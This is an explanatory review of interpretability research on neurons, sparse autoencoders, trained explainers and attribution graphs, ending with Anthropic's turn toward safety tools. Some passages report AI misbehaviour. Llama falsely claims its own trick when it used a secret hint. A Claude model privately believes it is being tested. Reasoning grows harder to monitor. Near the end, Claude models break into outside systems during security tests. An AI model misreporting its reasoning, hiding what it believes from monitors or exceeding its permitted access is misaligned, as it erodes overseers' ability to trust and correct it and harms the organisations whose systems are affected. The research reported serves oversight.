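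Transluce had started with single neurons. In October 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al.) provided a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron, and a second model tried to predict from each one when the neuron would be active. The researchers kept the description that gave the best predictions. In a talk that December, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt said the descriptions were as good as human ones or slightly better. The October release based a similar comparison on automated metrics, which score how well a description predicts a neuron's activity and may miss the neuron's effect on the model's output.

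Huang and colleagues instead trained an explainer to answer questions about what the same Llama model was doing. Its encoder turns Llama's activations into a short list of concepts, and its decoder answers questions from that list.

The encoder reads a layer near the middle of Llama, where each token (a word or piece of a word) has 4,096 activations. It has learned 32,768 directions, which are its concepts. It scores each concept by taking the inner product of the activations with that direction, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

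a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, the rows of W_enc are the directions, b is a learned adjustment to each score, and W_emb turns the remaining scores back into 4,096 numbers. If there were only four concepts, with scores of 0.2, 3.1, 1.4 and −0.5, and the encoder kept two, it would pass 3.1 and 1.4 to W_emb.

The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small number of extra trainable weights. It receives a′ and a question in ordinary English, but not the original activations, so a person can check which concepts an answer could have come from. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it produces must be useful for many questions.

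In the first stage of training, Llama reads two consecutive stretches of web text, each 16 tokens long. The encoder passes on the concepts from the second stretch, and the decoder has to predict the next 16 tokens, which requires no human labels. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama has assumed about a user, such as whether the user is married. Huang and colleagues trained it on 78 such attributes and held out two, gender and age, for testing.

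Steinhardt writes that the approach combines the aims of the ambitious and pragmatic camps. The explainer can answer practical questions, often with answers that people can check, and its training rewards it for learning as much as possible about the model. He expects a large enough explainer, trained on enough data, to approach a complete understanding of the model. The evidence for this is still thin. The explainer improved with more text, but the interpretability of its concepts began to level off somewhere between 72 and 144 million tokens. Ordinary SAEs that used 50 features at a time overtook it. The researchers suspect that predicting text may be too easy a task to keep teaching the encoder new concepts.

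### Reading or guessing

A language model can give a plausible answer to almost any question, so a good answer from the decoder doesn't show that it came from the activations. Even if it did, the decoder might only have recovered the prompt from the activations and answered from its text. The answer would then reveal nothing about what Llama was doing with the prompt. Some of the tests rule out these possibilities better than others. Most of them compare the decoder with LatentQA, an earlier method that reads the activations directly, with no list of concepts in between.

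| Test | Could a reader find the answer in the text? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and age that Llama assumes | Not always in the user's message, the only part from which the decoder got activations | About as accurate as LatentQA |
| Harmful request disguised as a dream | Yes, the prompt names the harmful act | Recognised in 50% of cases, against under 30% for all other methods |
| Secret hint to a maths problem | Yes, the hint is in the user's message | Some success with 16 concepts, best result with no limit |
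| Concept injected into the activations | No, the message is just "Hi." | Named far more often than by LatentQA or Llama itself |

In the maths test, Llama had to find, for example, the 9,950th prime number. It could not do so without the hint, so it must have used the hint whenever it answered correctly. When asked directly, it tended to say it had used a clever trick of its own. The decoder revealed the hint more often. A decoder that always said yes would also score well, but this one had recovered at least part of the message, since some of its answers mentioned a "top-secret shortcut", the wording of the hint.

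The experiment with injected concepts is the best evidence that the decoder was not guessing. For each of 58 concepts, the researchers made a steering vector from one paragraph about the concept and one about something else. They added the vector to Llama's activations on "Hi." and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. A decoder that ignored the activations could have named the right concept only by chance. The decoder also had not been trained on steered activations. But the researchers had planted these concepts deliberately, and the internal states that lead a model to deceive someone may be much harder to detect.

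*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to think that trained explainers do more than guess from general knowledge. The researchers trained models to describe their own features and the causes of their own outputs, using the results of established interpretability methods as the correct answers. The models could answer some new questions, which the researchers attribute partly to the models' access to their own internals.

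It is harder to tell whether the decoder gives the real reason for a behaviour. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts, which Huang and colleagues count as independent support. But that description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have little to do with liability. Even a concept that was clearly about liability could be active without causing the refusal.

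Llama also often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder about such errors, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were active in over 90% of cases. The date explanation is much more convincing, because suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error in earlier work at Transluce.

A commenter on Steinhardt's post was enthusiastic about the approach and recommended stress-testing it on prompts unlike those in training. That seems right, since a decoder is most likely to guess when its input is unfamiliar.

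### Back to neurons

Transluce returned to single neurons in January 2026 with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann. They found that circuits of neurons could be as small as circuits of SAE features. Researchers who preferred SAEs had generally believed that neuron circuits would be too large.

They used sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which Llama should prefer "does" to "do". To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values, as Gao also does, and calculated

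faithfulness = (c − e) / (m − e)

where m is the whole model's preference for the correct verb, c is the preference with only the circuit intact, and e is the preference when average values replace everything. If m = 10, e = 2 and c = 9.6, faithfulness is 7.6/8 = 0.95. Arora and colleagues came close to 1 with about 200 neurons.

Earlier comparisons had used the output of each block of neurons, after the network had mixed their activations together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution then closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Neurons are also parts of the network itself, so nobody has to train an SAE or worry about what it leaves out. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders: Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise* (2026) suggests a similar overlap with transcoders, relatives of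 SAEs that imitate a whole block of neurons.

The researchers then asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 that had especially meaningful descriptions in the set Transluce released in 2024. These 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, Llama named the capital of a different state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of just one neuron switched Llama's top answer from the capital to the state.

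This is good evidence that the neurons do roughly what their descriptions suggest. It doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, and a circuit can be small even if its neurons have several. The description of one of the neurons that help Llama say "Austin" is about words ending in "un". The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand, which makes it easier to find a simple explanation. They say a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

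In April 2026 the same four researchers automated more of the process in *ADAG*. Their software traces a circuit, works out what affects each neuron and what the neuron affects, groups similar neurons, and has a language model describe each group. People no longer have to pick out the neurons that fit the explanation, but they still have to steer each group to check the language model's description.

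## Chris Olah's talk and the research programme behind it

Olah's keynote described how Anthropic's interpretability research had developed, according to *NeurIPS 2025*, which lists it with Kim's among its author's favourites. The conference listing gives little beyond the talk's title, *Reflections on Interpretability*. His team's publications show the main stages of the research, though he may have emphasised different ones in the talk. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes Olah as one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding the inner workings of AI models. That programme began at Google and OpenAI, before Anthropic existed, with networks that recognise images.

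### From car detectors to Claude

In 2020 Olah's team at OpenAI published the paper *Zoom In*, which made three speculative claims about neural networks. According to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, the first was that features are the fundamental units of these networks. Much of the evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network.

In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compared a trained network to a compiled program that never had any source code. A neuron is like a variable in the program, and the weights are like the instructions that define it. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars. Its weights connect it to earlier neurons that detect windows, wheels and car bodies, and it responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah and his colleagues studied neurons that detect curves and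 understood them well enough to write a replacement circuit by hand.

Polysemantic neurons were the main obstacle. In the same talk, Olah said that the value of mechanistic interpretability for safety would depend on solving superposition. If a network represents unrelated features with the same neurons, a researcher can't tell what its weights are doing, and unexpected behaviour might suddenly appear.

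His team had shown in toy models that a network will store five features in two dimensions if the features are sparse enough. Neighbouring features then point 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 produces a false readout of 0.31 for each of its neighbours. Replacing negative numbers with zero removed the interference when there were three features, but here the interference is positive, so the network must also subtract a little from every readout.

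Anthropic tried to undo the folding with SAEs. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), its researchers trained one on a single-layer language model and rated how well they could interpret its features and the model's neurons, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. The following year they extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began to claim to be the bridge.

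A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* quoted Olah on what he wanted to know next: "What are the algorithms that are embedded in these models?"

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model's features influence one another and the output as the model responds to one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

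The researchers trained a transcoder to imitate the model's blocks of neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the neurons. Then they ran a prompt and recorded which features were active. They added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the real model's. They also recorded the attention patterns, which determine how much information the model moves from one word to another, and held them fixed.

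Once the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Suppose two features feed into a third. If their activations are 2 and 3 and their connection strengths are 0.5 and −0.1, they contribute 1.0 and −0.3. With an error term of 0.2, the target's total input is 0.9. The graph has an arrow for each contribution, so a researcher can start from the model's answer and work backwards to the words of the prompt.

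A complete graph is too large to read, so the researchers removed the parts that had little effect on the answer and grouped similar features by hand. They then tested the simplified explanation by changing the features in the original model.

In one case they gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Claude had therefore planned the rhyme, at least in this poem, although it produces a word or less at a time and could have improvised most of the line before looking for a rhyme.

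The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in a successful graph, an important step may be hidden in an error term, and because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't explain why the model used information from one word and ignored another. Anthropic's cases included the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Transluce later traced through neurons.

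### When features interfere

While Olah's team tried to identify features despite superposition, two papers at the San Diego workshop examined its consequences. One traced adversarial attacks to interference, and the example of three features in two dimensions illustrates how such an attack could work. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the readout of the second feature and can change the strength of each feature by at most 0.1. If every feature had its own neuron, the attacker could raise the readout by only 0.1. When the three features share a plane, lowering each of the other two adds another 0.05, for a total of 0.2. A real network has many more overlapping features, and their small contributions can add up.

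*NeurIPS 2025* reports that the paper used interference to explain two known facts: an attack designed for one network often fools another, and some classes of image are easier to attack than others. The first fact would make sense if networks with similar training arrange their features in similar ways, since they would then share the same weaknesses.

The paper on correlated data considered features that tend to occur together. Interference between two such features can be useful if one is usually good evidence for the other. For example, if their directions are 60 degrees apart, the inner product is 0.5, and when both features have strength 1, both readouts rise to 1.5. Besides the ordered circles, the researchers found that correlated data can produce clusters of related features like those in language models. Two features may therefore share neurons because they are related, so a researcher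 can learn something from the overlap.

### "Already clean"

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata on 15 October 2026, goes much further. Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that he and much of the field misread the original evidence for superposition. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first using a second network, such as an SAE, to untangle them.

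Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements from later years, and now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He did not make the network larger or change its training data, so a shortage of neurons is unlikely to have made the original layer hard to interpret. He also trained versions that varied in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific cars, but they did not mix unrelated things.

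Cammarata also rejects the two most famous examples. The first is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks it detects a V shape they share. The second is a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.

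This is good evidence about InceptionV1, but language models could be different. Olah said in his 2023 talk that language models showed much more superposition than image models. Cammarata therefore also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", because they can represent different things in this kind of model. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

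The new figure depends a lot on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably count two unrelated jobs. The weakest activations also make jobs hard to count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, but he kept a rough number in the essay because early readers felt lost without one.

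The essay also attracted attention outside the field. OpenAI was discussing buying or partnering with Goodfire around this time, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Nanda, however, objected that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. It also reports an estimate from Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, that people in the field understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

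Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, just as a person could know what every word in a language means and still be unable to follow a long argument written in it.

### What a neuron adds

Some later experiments examined a neuron's output as well as what activates it. For each word, a language model keeps a running list of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its current activation, even if it activates for several unrelated reasons.

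Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". The description Transluce released for this neuron in 2024 covers when it is active but doesn't mention John.

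Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that recalling a single fact usually involves many neurons, but these generally represent concepts related to the fact. These findings support Cammarata's view that neurons are meaningful units. They also mean that describing a neuron only by when it is active can make its role look less coherent than it is.

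In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in a language model's residual stream, which has a greater need for compression, but not in its neurons. She thinks that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. If she is right, the example of three features in a plane would still be a reasonable picture of the residual stream, but a poor one of the neurons that read from it.

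### How many neurons at once?

In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The paper argues that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture them, and that researchers can predict when they will be active. An explanation can still be unmanageable even if each neuron is easy to describe.

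They tested sparsity by keeping only the most active neurons for each token and setting the others to zero. They used a version of Qwen in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But they left untouched one expert that handles every token. inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons overall, compared with 7.8% in the chosen experts alone.

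inneratom-ai then asked how many neurons other models need if their error may rise by the same 2.9%. The study covered 23 open models, including four families without routers:

| Family | Smallest and largest model, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
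| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons that a model needs falls as it gets larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number of neurons it needs still rises. No person could read through 286,000 neurons to find out why a model chose one word.

The study did not test whether individual neurons have clear meanings, so it doesn't refute Cammarata's 90% estimate. It also measured what a model needs to predict text in general, and a particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons, as the Transluce circuits of about 200 suggest. But the result makes it doubtful that a researcher could understand a large model just by reading the neurons that matter, one by one.

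Neurons have also had mixed results on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much like the SAEs in Google DeepMind's tests. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

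### Anthropic changes its priorities

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme for the third workshop, at ICML 2026, to encourage debate between ambitious and pragmatic approaches to interpretability, alongside presentations of new methods.

Anthropic's own work had begun to include more tools for inspecting models before and after release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone:

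activation h → description → reconstructed activation ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, so the description has to contain information about the activation. Unlike Transluce's explainer, the first copy doesn't need a question, so its description can include something the researcher hadn't thought to ask about.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested without saying so in its output. Such cases had been hard to identify in Sonnet 4.5. The method also helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The agents could succeed even without access to the model's training data, which they could otherwise have searched for suspicious documents.

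However, the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true. A description could contain a false statement and still help the second copy reconstruct the activation, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Anthropic also introduced the Jacobian lens, which shows the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many words, but some of the tables are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters, makes a separate table for each cluster, and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Anthropic was also still developing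 SAEs, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new variety.

Anthropic's interpretability team published an account of its own change in priorities on 3 December 2026, almost exactly a year after Google DeepMind announced its pivot. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

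One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write out less of their reasoning, monitors will have to look at activations.

Anthropic also needs to explain misbehaviour that has already happened. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. It matters a great deal whether Claude still believed the instructions when it broke in, but transcripts of what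 it did and wrote may not be enough to settle this. Lindsey therefore considers such investigations a natural use of interpretability.

The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It is also continuing some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training. Part of this research is also practical, because Anthropic wants to predict how a change in training will affect a model's alignment before making the change.
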